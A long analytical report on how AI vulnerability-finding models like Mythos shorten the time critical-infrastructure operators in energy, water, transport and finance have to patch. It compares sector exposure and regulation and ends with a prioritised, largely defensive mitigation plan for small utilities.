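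Attackers may not have to wait for an open model. They can buy stolen accounts, or copy a model by training another one on its answers (distillation). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of its cases involved a Mythos-class model, and that was a case of illicit distillation. Attackers used weaker Claude models in the others. Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed on its own service, but this is some sign that holding back the model worked for a few months.

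When an open model catches up, it will probably be cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it paid $12.50 and $0.28. At the lower prices, an attacker could afford to try to attack many more utilities.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The count of serious flaws from Glasswing was above 10,000 in June and exceeded 33,000 by October, when it also included those from Anthropic's own open-source scans. Repairs have grown much more slowly, though the share of flaws repaired depends heavily on what one counts.

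| What is counted | Found | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All flaws reported by partners and Anthropic, October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
| Open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| All open-source findings in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 marked as fixed | 0.6% |

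The May figures are from Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, and the October count of patches is from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The lowest share comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the result "a staggering failure". That seems too harsh, because most of the 37,966 findings had not reached the software's maintainers, who couldn't repair flaws they hadn't heard of. The ledger also misses repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

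The 12 per cent is a fairer measure, but it is still low. It had not improved by November, even though many of the reports were only weeks old in May. Techzine gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but that average can include only flaws that have been patched. It will rise once the slow cases, which were still open, are patched too.

Part of the delay is at Anthropic. In October it had checked by hand only about 6,000 of its roughly 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meanwhile, maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked it to slow down.

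The October count for partners is rough because it rests on reports from 33 organisations, which sorted their findings in different ways (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders*, 2026). If some of them reported flaws but not patches, the true share repaired is higher than 7 per cent. Outsiders can't check the data, and in June Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to take it on trust. He also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

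Some software owners can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150 before releasing that version, and it can send the fixes directly to users' computers. It can do this because it writes the code, employs the engineers and controls the updates, whereas a water company does none of these things for its PLCs.

These counts may also overstate the danger, because attackers use few of the flaws that researchers publish. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442. It may have missed some, and attackers without a strong exploit-writing model may have ignored flaws that a better-equipped group would use. Still, fixing the right few hundred flaws helps a defender more than the totals suggest. In October Anthropic conceded that the risk had not fallen enough. It added that state-sponsored groups have spent years gaining footholds in these systems, and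 fixing the flaw that let an intruder in doesn't remove the intruder.

### From disclosure to attack

A patch and its announcement help attackers find the flaw, so defenders need to install the patch before attackers exploit it. The only recent average I found is from *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* (Schmitter, 2026), which reports that the time from disclosure to exploitation had dropped to 12 hours by April 2026. I would not rely on this average, because it presumably includes only flaws that attackers did exploit and so doesn't measure how likely exploitation is. Other figures in circulation measure different things. For example, the 25 minutes that Infobae quotes from Palo Alto Networks is how long the fastest AI-assisted intruders take to steal data after getting in.

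Exactly how long defenders have matters little to a plant that must wait months for an outage to install security fixes, because it will be open to attack for most of that wait.

Anthropic now also thinks that keeping a flaw secret gives defenders less time than it used to. From 1 January 2027, it will disclose serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because it increasingly sees other people finding the same flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, it will agree a timetable with the supplier.

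For the water plant whose supplier released a patch in May and whose outage came in October, full details could have come out in mid-June under the old rule and at the start of June under the new one. That is about two weeks earlier, but the plant waits until October to install the patch under either rule. The supplier could also ask for a longer timetable for a PLC. I doubt this exception will cover an open-source library that runs inside the plant's operator screens, since the library's maintainers may not know it is there.

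Some of Anthropic's reports of serious flaws have already passed the current 90-day deadline, and it is giving those maintainers 30 more days. It announced this in mid-November, so the first of these flaws could become public in the second half of December, some presumably without a patch.

### Whom the same tool helps

Attackers seem to have the advantage in the short run. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* gives the traditional reason, that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to secure the whole system. IAPS adds that attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work. Operators also have to test patches before installing them, because a bad patch may stop the water supply, whereas an attacker whose exploit fails can try again.

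CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that this question distracts from the urgent problem of AI making existing methods faster and cheaper, and that defenders who concentrate on AI-discovered zero-days may prepare for the wrong attacks. This fits the incidents of 2026. Defenders have no lead time left to estimate for default passwords and exposed controllers, because attackers could already exploit them years ago. The argument is weaker for 2027, since attackers rely on old methods partly because they lack better ones. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has already confirmed one case of attackers using a zero-day developed with AI.

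The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run depends on software having a limited number of flaws. If a developer scans its code with the best available model before release and fixes the flaws it finds, an attacker with the same model should find few others. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end zero-days, according to HotHardware. Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders".

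The best available evidence on this is how often different people find the same flaw. In early November, Anthropic's ledger listed 7,349 findings individually and marked about 1,650 of them, more than a fifth, as duplicates. VulnCheck's explanation is that other people found these flaws first while the reports were waiting. If so, attackers will find many of the same flaws, which makes slow repair dangerous. But if everyone keeps finding the same flaws, the supply is probably limited, and each repair permanently leaves attackers with fewer to use. A better model may still find new flaws in the same code, so developers would have to repeat the work with every generation of models and get each new model before attackers do.

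### Equipment that is rarely patched

The long run may be different for a plant. A patch protects the owners who install it, but releasing it makes a previously obscure flaw public, which exposes the owners who don't.

Suppose the supplier of a PLC used to announce two flaws a year, spread evenly, and the plant installs patches once a year. Each flaw then stays open for six months on average, so the PLC has an average of one publicly known, unpatched flaw. If AI raises the number announced to 12 a year, that average rises to six. An office that installs each patch after two weeks would average about half an open flaw, even at the higher rate. The plant's average returns to one only when discoveries fall to two a year again.

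That could happen for a product whose supplier keeps searching for weaknesses and fixing them. If the supplier has abandoned a controller, the count never falls, because every new discovery stays open until the owner replaces the device. If suppliers sold only thoroughly scanned controllers from 2028 and a plant replaced a fifteenth of its stock each year, it would have replaced half by mid-2035 and all of them by 2043. Some weaknesses would remain even then, because a search for coding errors won't fix, for example, a controller designed to accept commands without checking who sent them.

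Defenders could therefore plausibly gain the long-run advantage in browsers and cloud services within a few years. In plants with old equipment, they will gain it only as fast as that equipment is replaced, if they gain it at all.

### An estimate

The starting date and the repair time vary too much between defenders to give a single figure for the window, but a rough range for each kind of defender is possible. I assume attackers gain general access between early October 2026, the date Stamos's estimate implies, and early June 2027, the far end of Anthropic's forecast. The lower end of AISI's range would give August, but Kimi K3's results make that look too early for exploits. The repair times are my own round numbers, and 12 months for a controller is probably optimistic because, if the plant has just missed an outage, it leaves the supplier no time to write the patch.

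| Defender | First access | Repair time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker that controls its own updates | Early April 2026 | 1 month | 5 to 13 months |
| US power company, office systems | Early September 2026 | 1 month | 0 to 8 months |
| US power company, controllers | Early September 2026 | 12 months | −11 to −3 months |
| Small water company, controllers | Early October 2026 | 12 months | −12 to −4 months |

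The negative figures are the most reliable part of this table. The figure for the water company's controllers would reach zero only if attackers had to wait until October 2027, which is later than any of the estimates above. The positive figures are much less certain, because a capable open-weight model could appear next week, and a state that steals or builds a strong model will have it before the general public does.

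The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* suggests that organisations measure how long they take to make a working change to each of their systems after identifying a problem. An operator can't find out when attackers will catch up, but it can count the days from announcement to installation for its last five patches. If patching its controllers takes many months, it should plan for them to still have known flaws when attackers have the tools to exploit them.

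## How exposure and capacity to respond differ across the four sectors

Sectors, like individual defenders, differ in how long repairs take, how much harm an attack could do, how much staff and money they have to prevent it, and what rules require them to act.

A less urgent repair can still result in more harm if it takes longer. In the earlier example, a small pumping station's exposed controller added about $1,700 of expected harm a week. If the utility needs 26 weeks to get its board's approval and find a technician, the expected harm comes to about $44,000. If a flaw in a bank's payment software adds $20,000 a week and the bank patches it in two weeks, the total is $40,000. The bank's flaw is nearly twelve times as urgent, but the utility's delay does slightly more harm, and the utility is far less able to afford it.

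### Energy

Large power companies have their own security teams, and a few have been testing Mythos models since late summer. The United States also has about 2,000 utilities, most of them small, that are owned by towns and other public bodies. Attackers can reach both kinds through office networks, suppliers' connections and remote access. According to Power Magazine, they can also use the smart meters, inverters and cloud services that utilities have connected while modernising the grid.

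The worst plausible harm is a regional blackout lasting days or longer, which would also stop water pumps, trains and card payments. Ukraine's distribution companies restored power within hours by operating their equipment by hand. Manual operation would not be enough if an attack damaged large transformers, because replacements can take more than a year to arrive.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces the CIP standards, which are binding security rules for the high-voltage grid. Ball (2025), who heads E-ISAC, told Congress that the standards cover access controls, malware prevention, incident response and supply-chain risk. E-ISAC is part of NERC but works separately from its enforcement staff so that utilities will trust it enough to share information voluntarily.

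The standards rate each system as high, medium or low impact. For high- and medium-impact systems, a utility must check for new patches at least every 35 days. Within 35 days of each check, it must install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. A patch that comes out just after a check can wait 70 days, or longer if the utility has a plan. This schedule suits plants that can't restart equipment at will, but it wasn't designed for attackers who need only hours. Denaburg, who manages cybersecurity programmes at the American Public Power Association, points out that frontier models can sometimes combine several minor weaknesses into a working exploit. A utility that puts minor flaws at the end of its plan may need to reconsider them together.

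Low-impact sites have lighter requirements. A recent standard, CIP-003-9, mainly adds control over suppliers' remote access to these sites. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* describes it as extending baseline requirements to them for the first time, but earlier versions already required some protection there. Most local distribution lines and substations are outside the federal standards, so a small town utility that only distributes power may have no binding federal cyber rule.

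Ratings can also understate the risk. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary of federal audits, reports that some new generators ran before their owners registered them and that some shared control centres were rated low impact. Suppose one control centre runs ten wind farms of 200 megawatts each. No single farm matters much to the grid, but an intruder in the control centre could switch off all 2,000 megawatts at once. The standards normally give a control centre a medium rating if it controls at least 1,500 megawatts of generation.

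In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level about the electricity demand of AI data centres, not about AI-enabled attacks. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre load NERC had evaluated would behave in a disturbance. E-ISAC sends threat warnings through a secure portal, so outsiders can't tell how much NERC has told utilities about AI-enabled attacks.

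Small public utilities receive threat warnings through their association, the American Public Power Association. In August it passed on the government's warning about Siemens controllers, which noted that the agencies had seen similar activity against other equipment. The association's assessment programme, the Cybersecurity Accelerator Program, lets utilities earn a diamond, platinum or gold designation. Applications were due by 30 June, but S&P Global reports that the association extended the deadline through July so that more utilities could join. Utilities that take part still have to find the money for repairs.

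Some of that money may come from Project Armor, a Department of Energy scheme that pays for assessments and for cyber and physical upgrades at energy sites. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes it as a five-year scheme, so many sites will probably wait until well after attackers are likely to have a Mythos-class model.

### Water

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four-fifths of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Their pumping stations and tanks are often far from any wired connection, so the utility or its contractor installs a cellular modem so someone can check the water level without driving out. If the modem has a public internet address and nothing restricts access to it, the controller is exposed to the internet. This was the most common arrangement among the systems that attackers targeted in July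 2026.

Larger water systems have weaknesses too. In 2024 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scanned 1,062 drinking water systems from the outside and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them. The scanned systems serve about 193 million people, so they are mostly larger ones.

At worst, an attack could send out unsafe water before anyone noticed, but lost pressure, a boil-water notice or a few days without supply are much more likely. John Gallagher of Viakoo told SecureWorld that a successful attack on one small utility isn't a broad public threat, because American water systems are scattered and varied. He is right that the systems aren't physically connected, but the July campaign shows that attackers can attack many separate systems that share a type of controller and the same mistake.

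In March 2023 the EPA tried to make cybersecurity part of the sanitary surveys in which states inspect public water systems. Inspectors would have had to treat a serious weakness in the control systems as they would a physical defect, such as a cracked tank. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two water industry associations, arguing that the agency had imposed a new duty by memorandum without the rulemaking the law requires. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, about six weeks before attackers took over the controller at Aliquippa.

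No equivalent federal duty has replaced it. A 2018 law still requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including the security of their computers, and to write an emergency response plan. The smaller of these systems had to certify their latest assessments by the end of June 2026, and their plans are due by the end of the year. The law requires a utility to look for exposed controllers but not to disconnect them, and it doesn't apply to the four-fifths of systems below the size limit.

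Compliance has also been poor. The EPA said in May 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law's basic requirements. The agency may have picked systems it was already worried about, in which case the national rate is lower.

Some in the water industry would prefer a body like NERC, in which utilities help to write binding standards and the EPA approves them. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would create one. This would be better than the 2018 law, but NERC's standards took years to write and phase in, and most small water systems have far less money than a power company.

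In 2026 the response has mostly been advice and offers of help. CISA's August guidance tells water utilities to find and remove exposed equipment, change default passwords and secure any remote access they need. Christopher Hills of BeyondTrust, a company that sells access-control products, told SecureWorld that dealing with default passwords takes follow-through rather than investment in modern security tools. That makes the water sector's most urgent work unusually cheap, but a utility whose cybersecurity is handled by someone in their spare time may still not do it for months.

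### Transport

Transport is the hardest of the four sectors to describe as a whole, because a railway's signals, an airport's check-in desks and a port's cranes have little in common. Most of the recent cyberattacks that disrupted transport came through ordinary business systems or suppliers. In July 2023, ransomware stopped container handling at the Japanese port of Nagoya for more than two days. In September 2025, an attack on a supplier of check-in software disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports, and staff had to check passengers in by hand.

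Some transport equipment has weaknesses that no software patch can fix. In August 2023 someone stopped about 20 trains in Poland by sending a false emergency-stop signal over an old radio system that didn't check who was sending it. The trains stopped safely, as designed. The worst plausible harm in rail is a fatal collision, but safety equipment is built to stop trains when something fails, so halting traffic would usually be much easier for an attacker than causing a crash. The comparable dangers for a pipeline are a rupture and a long fuel shortage.

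Budgets and staffing vary as much as the equipment. A national freight railway or a large airline can run a security centre day and night, whereas a small bus agency or regional airport may be no better staffed than a water utility.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing binding cyber directives to pipelines within weeks of the 2021 Colonial shutdown, and to higher-risk railways that December. It imposed similar requirements on airports and airlines in March 2023. The first pipeline rules specified particular technical measures, which operators found hard to apply to industrial equipment, so in 2022 the agency replaced many of these with required outcomes. For example, a pipeline company must separate its networks well enough for the control system to keep operating safely when the office network is compromised, which Colonial couldn't be sure of at the time of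 its shutdown.

The directives cover only the operators the agency considers most critical, and they expire unless it renews them. In November 2024, the agency proposed permanent rules for about 300 pipeline, rail and bus operators. The Coast Guard regulates ports. Its rule took effect in July 2025 and gives ports and US-flagged ships until July 2027 to submit cybersecurity plans. That deadline is after the latest date in the earlier estimate of when attackers will gain general access.

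European aviation moved sooner. EU rules known as Part-IS, which took full effect in February 2026, require airlines, airports and air traffic control providers to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety.

No transport regulator seems to have set a public deadline for operators in response to the Mythos launch. Transport operators may get some indirect help from Anthropic's October programme for OT.

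### Finance

Financial firms can't reduce their exposure as easily as a water company can, because customers and other banks have to reach them over networks all day. But they mostly run IT, they patch much faster than plants do, and the large ones employ their own developers. In the worst plausible case, an attack would stop payments at several institutions for days, or corrupt records so badly that nobody trusts the balances. Sukand Ramachandran of the consultancy BCG warned that customers could be locked out of their accounts if their bank has no clean, separately held copies of its data (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

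Finance ministers and central bankers reacted to Mythos Preview within days, as they prepared to meet in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The model dominated discussion there, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". The US Treasury secretary had already called in the heads of the largest Wall Street banks. Canada's banking regulator warned its largest institutions in July, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

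The EU went furthest when the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) explains that fast patching may not be enough, because banks have to test a large number of critical patches before installing them. For example, if a bank can test 40 critical patches a month and suppliers release 100, it can leave 60 flaws open or install 60 untested patches and risk causing an outage. Plants face the same choice, but a bank can at least hire more testers and test on a copy of its systems.

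On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB) acted on the warning by telling the chief executives of the euro area's most important banks to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, named responsibilities and dates (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wants banks to begin with faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, and to protect internet-facing systems first. The ECB also postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February to free up staff for this work. Few supervisors in any sector have dropped a task when adding one, and this is probably the part of the letter that other regulators could copy most easily. The euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley had the same deadline (Pape, *ECB tells banks*).

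The ECB could act quickly because it could build on an existing law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, DORA has required EU financial firms to manage technology risk, report major incidents, test their defences and control the risks from suppliers. It also lets the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the EU's regulators for banking, insurance and markets, oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on. The ESAs designated the first 19 of these companies in November 2025. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) reports that they have questioned relevant suppliers about frontier AI and used the answers to set priorities for their 2027 oversight. No authority has comparable powers over the companies that supply controllers to waterworks.

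DORA's requirements are lighter for small firms. The ESAs want each firm to match its measures to its size, risk and links to other firms, and suggest measures ranging from basic automated scanning to AI tools that manage security flaws in real time. This is fair, but attackers can still use a small firm to reach a larger one. The ESRB warns that some security costs are fixed regardless of an institution's size, and that the weakest institution may affect the stability of the whole system.

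British authorities chose to persuade financial firms rather than compel them. In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said in their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost. They listed what firms should be doing and said none of it was a new expectation. By October, supervisors were encouraging the largest British banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a system entirely independent of the bank's main technology that can take over if the main one fails. Such systems are expensive to build and maintain, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times.

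*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that US regulators had set no formal expectations by late May. By October, three of them were asking banks of all sizes about AI agents, Chinese models and how they would shut down an autonomous system, but had not yet told banks what to do. US banks already have binding duties, such as notifying their regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours. Orrick (2026) reports that one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said in the spring that banks with multifactor authentication and timely patching would cope better with AI-enabled attacks.

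Community banks are the weakest part of the finance sector. The OCC alone supervises 961 banks, from small local ones to global ones, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). According to Dortch's *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (2026), written for the community banks' trade association, small banks lack the developers and software teams that large ones have. They rent their account-keeping software from a few core providers, so they mostly have to wait for those providers to patch it.

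They also have little power to speed up that patch. PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes* quotes a submission to the regulator saying that high switching costs "effectively prevent core migration". Other submissions come from technology companies that would gain from a more open market, but small banks have long made this complaint. If a provider serves 500 banks and takes 20 days to repair a flaw, all 500 are exposed for 20 days, however careful each one is. The same arrangement helps once the patch is ready, because the provider can install it for every bank, which no supplier can do for 500 pumping stations.

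Community banks got attention later than large banks. In mid-April, their association, the ICBA, was approaching Glasswing members to make sure community banks' views were considered, while JPMorganChase was already using Mythos (ICBA, 2026). Trump's June AI order promised community banks help about a month and a half after big-bank chief executives discussed Mythos at the White House (American Banker, *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*).

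### European and British rules across sectors

The EU's NIS2 directive sets similar duties for energy, transport, drinking water and many other sectors, while DORA takes precedence for financial firms. NIS2 requires organisations to manage cyber risk, including risk from suppliers, and to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Their leaders must approve and oversee their cyber risk measures. The most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

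NIS2 is an EU directive, so it takes effect only through national laws, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting them. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states for not reporting full adoption, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the rules. NIS2 also excludes most organisations below about 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, so many small water suppliers are exempt.

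Britain still relies on regulations from 2018, which cover water companies that supply at least 200,000 people, as well as large energy and transport operators. A few large companies supply most homes in England and Wales, so the water threshold excludes far fewer customers than a comparison with the American one would suggest. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 and MPs debated in January 2026, would add data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and designated critical suppliers. It would also require a first incident report within 24 hours and raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover. Many of its duties would need further regulations after Parliament passes it, so operators can't count on it to improve their suppliers' security during the dangerous period.

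### The four sectors compared

| | Energy | Water | Transport | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical exposure | Office networks, remote access, suppliers; old control equipment | Controllers on cellular modems, default passwords | Business systems and shared suppliers; some old signalling | Internet-facing services, shared software and cloud suppliers |
| Worst plausible harm | Regional blackout for days or longer | Unsafe water in a town; more often, lost supply | Collision or pipeline rupture; more often, stopped traffic | Payments stopped for days, or corrupted records |
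| Money and staff | Good at large utilities, thin at small public ones | Very thin at most US systems | From strong at large operators to thin at small ones | Strong at large banks; community banks depend on providers |
| Binding rules | NERC standards for the high-voltage grid; NIS2 | US: assessments and plans above 3,300 people; NIS2 above a size limit | TSA directives, Coast Guard rule; Part-IS, NIS2 | DORA in the EU; bank supervision elsewhere |
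| Response to frontier AI in 2026 | Model access for some; voluntary evaluations | Advice and voluntary help | Little from regulators in public | ECB deadline; British guidance; US questions |

Small US water systems are the least able to use a warning about frontier AI. Many have no one assigned to read it, no rule requiring them to act on it and no supplier that will fix the problem remotely. Community banks also lack specialists, but examiners check on them, and a core banking provider can patch many of them at once. Small public power utilities are in a position more like that of the water systems, although their association is more organised and they can draw on federal energy funding.

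The water systems lack the capacity to respond even though their most urgent repair may take a technician only an afternoon. Warning the contractors who installed the modems would probably do more good than warning the utilities, since one contractor may look after dozens of sites and already knows how to reach them.

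## What an operator should do, in what order and by when

An operator can start before deciding how capable the models are, because the first jobs are worth doing regardless. The order below suits a small or medium-sized utility that runs its own controllers. A bank would instead start with its internet-facing systems and its software suppliers.

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), issued with the FBI and two other agencies, lists five measures: take OT off the public internet, change default passwords, secure remote access, separate IT from OT, and practise running the plant by hand. The agencies use words such as "immediately" but give no dates, so the deadlines in this section are estimates of how fast a small utility could reasonably work.

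| Deadline | Work | Sign that it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Find and disconnect exposed devices; change default passwords; call every contractor with remote access | A scan from outside finds no controller or modem |
| Two months | Multifactor remote access; segmentation; offline copies of controller programs | Nobody can log in with a password alone, the billing office can't reach a PLC, and an engineer has loaded a stored program onto a spare |
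| Six months | Monitoring; faster patching of internet-facing IT; drills in manual operation | Staff notice a harmless test change to a controller, and each shift has run the plant by hand |
| Several years | Cyber-informed engineering; replacement of old equipment | No software command can cause the worst outcomes, and suppliers still support every controller |

A utility that starts in early December 2026 would finish the six-month work in early June 2027. That is also the latest date in the earlier estimate of when attackers will have general access to a model like Mythos Preview.

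### The first week

The utility first has to find out which of its equipment can be reached from the internet. NSA warns that owners who rely on contractors may not know that anyone can reach their controllers this way. A scan of the office's internet addresses will miss a pumping station whose modem uses an address from the mobile carrier, so the utility should also check its phone bills for modems that are missing from the plant drawings. CISA offered free scanning of internet-facing equipment in its July advisory, but it has since cut other free services, so the utility should check that this one is still running.

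The utility should call its contractor before anyone unplugs a modem. CISA notes that some service providers need the internet connection to monitor a site and may not know that attackers are targeting such devices. At a remote pumping station, that connection may be the only way to learn that a tank is overflowing. The utility needs to ask which sites the contractor can reach, how it reaches them, and what would stop working if the connection went down. If monitoring would stop, staff can visit the station each day until the contractor installs a private connection. CISA's suggestions include a private mobile network and an encrypted link between sites.

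The agencies differ on the next step. In its August list for Siemens controllers, NSA puts patching second, ahead of checking that controllers are off the internet. A small utility should probably reverse those two steps. Disconnecting a controller may take only an afternoon, whereas a patch may have to wait for an outage. Disconnecting also stops an attacker who knows the password. NSA does advise patching internet-facing controllers first, which makes sense for any that have to stay connected.

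CISA listed changing passwords second in 2025, but its July advisory puts it among the follow-up steps. The order hardly matters once a controller is offline. If a utility can't take a controller offline this week, changing the password is the most useful thing it can do today.

Some controllers have a switch that blocks changes to their program. CISA recommends setting it to the "run" position, but in July the agency added that engineers should check the program first, because the switch locks in whatever the controller is running. An attacker may already have removed the alarms, as happened at one US victim this year. If the program doesn't match a trusted copy, the utility should report it as an incident to the manufacturer and the authorities.

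### The first two months

Many old controllers can't check a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, but CISA points out that a gateway in front of the controller can. Contractors have to use the gateway too. The utility should close unused accounts and limit each remaining account to the equipment its owner works on.

For segmentation, CISA recommends an intermediate network where the control system leaves data for the office to collect, so that office computers never connect to the controllers. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, warns that dividing a network only through the settings of shared switches gives minimal protection, but accepts this as a temporary measure. A utility could therefore change the settings this month and buy separate switches when it has the money.

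Before separating the control network from the office network, engineers should find out which office services the control system depends on. ASD's ACSC lists login services, clocks, backups and the service that translates computer names into addresses. If the operators' screens check passwords against an office server, for example, blocking the connection could lock the operators out.

Offline copies of controller programs would have helped the owners of the Unitronics controllers whose programs attackers erased in 2023. CISA wants owners to test these copies and check them for malicious changes before restoring them. An attacker may have altered the program before the copy was made. The utility also needs at least one spare controller of each important type, because a stored program can't restore a device that an attacker has permanently disabled.

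### The first six months

Monitoring can start with an engineer comparing the program on each controller with the stored copy every week and looking for a work order that explains any difference. Larger utilities can add equipment that monitors traffic on the control network. NSA recommends recording what normal traffic looks like, then raising an alert when, for example, someone changes a controller outside a maintenance period.

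Collecting logs is easier than acting on them. Power Magazine reports a Palo Alto Networks finding that in 75 per cent of breaches, the victim's logs contained signs of the attack that nobody acted on in time. That figure may be high, because Palo Alto Networks sells products that combine such logs. Still, a utility with nobody to read alerts should arrange for someone to read them before it buys a system that produces more.

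Operators should speed up patching first on remote-access gateways, email servers and other internet-facing IT. A reasonable target is two weeks for an ordinary patch and two days when attackers are already using the flaw. Power Magazine also advises utilities to ask their suppliers whether they scan their own products with AI and how quickly they release patches.

Judging by the SANS survey, governments now ask for much more manual operation than most plants can manage. CISA launched its CI Fortify initiative on 5 May 2026, and TechInformed reports that the agency wants operators to plan for running safely for weeks or months while cut off from other networks. Operators should assume that phones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the control system. A small utility could start by practising for one shift, then for a whole day and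 a weekend, and write down what ran out first. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to come up in regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack, according to its client note *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

Operators also need to decide when to cut themselves off. ASD's ACSC recommends doing it in stages and gives the example of a fictitious electricity transmission company:

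1. Block staff who work remotely from the control systems.
2. Block remote access from computers on the company's own sites.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the control systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage. The Australian agency recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may not reveal every dependency. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water utilities to keep a paper copy of the plan, which staff can still read when the network is down.

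Isolated systems miss patches, outside specialists see less of what is happening in them, and staff have to carry files in on removable drives that may be infected. ASD's ACSC also expects utilities to compete for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis, so they have reason to check now what priority their contracts give them.

### The following years

Cyber-informed engineering and replacing old controllers take longest, but some of the work should not wait. An operator can install a smaller dosing pump at the next outage. Most utilities will need several budget cycles to build a fully separate control network, which ASD's ACSC defines as one that shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks.

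The utility can also add security requirements to its next tender now. In its July advisory, CISA urges manufacturers to ship products that don't expose their administration pages to the internet, to support multifactor login and to charge nothing extra for basic security. A utility that buys three controllers a year can require all of this in its tender, though it has little bargaining power. Several utilities buying together could insist on it.

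### How AI could change the order: an invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers can harm a water utility by two routes. Route A is an exposed controller at a pumping station, which an unskilled attacker can use. Route B runs through the office network into the control system. It requires skilled attackers but would cause more damage.

| | Serious attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
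|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A today | 0.2 | 0.3 | $500,000 | $30,000 |
| Route B today | 0.02 | 0.1 | $2 million | $4,000 |
| Route A if AI multiplies unskilled attempts by 5 | 1 | 0.3 | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Route B if AI multiplies skilled attempts by 25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2 million | $100,000 |

Suppose disconnecting the controller prevents nearly all the loss from route A, and segmentation does the same for route B. By the urgency formula, each week of delay now costs about $580 for A and $80 for B.

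If AI helps only unskilled attackers, the weekly cost of leaving A open rises to about $2,900, and the utility should do the work in the same order but faster. If AI helps only skilled attackers, leaving B open costs about $1,900 a week, compared with $580 for A, so B becomes more urgent than A.

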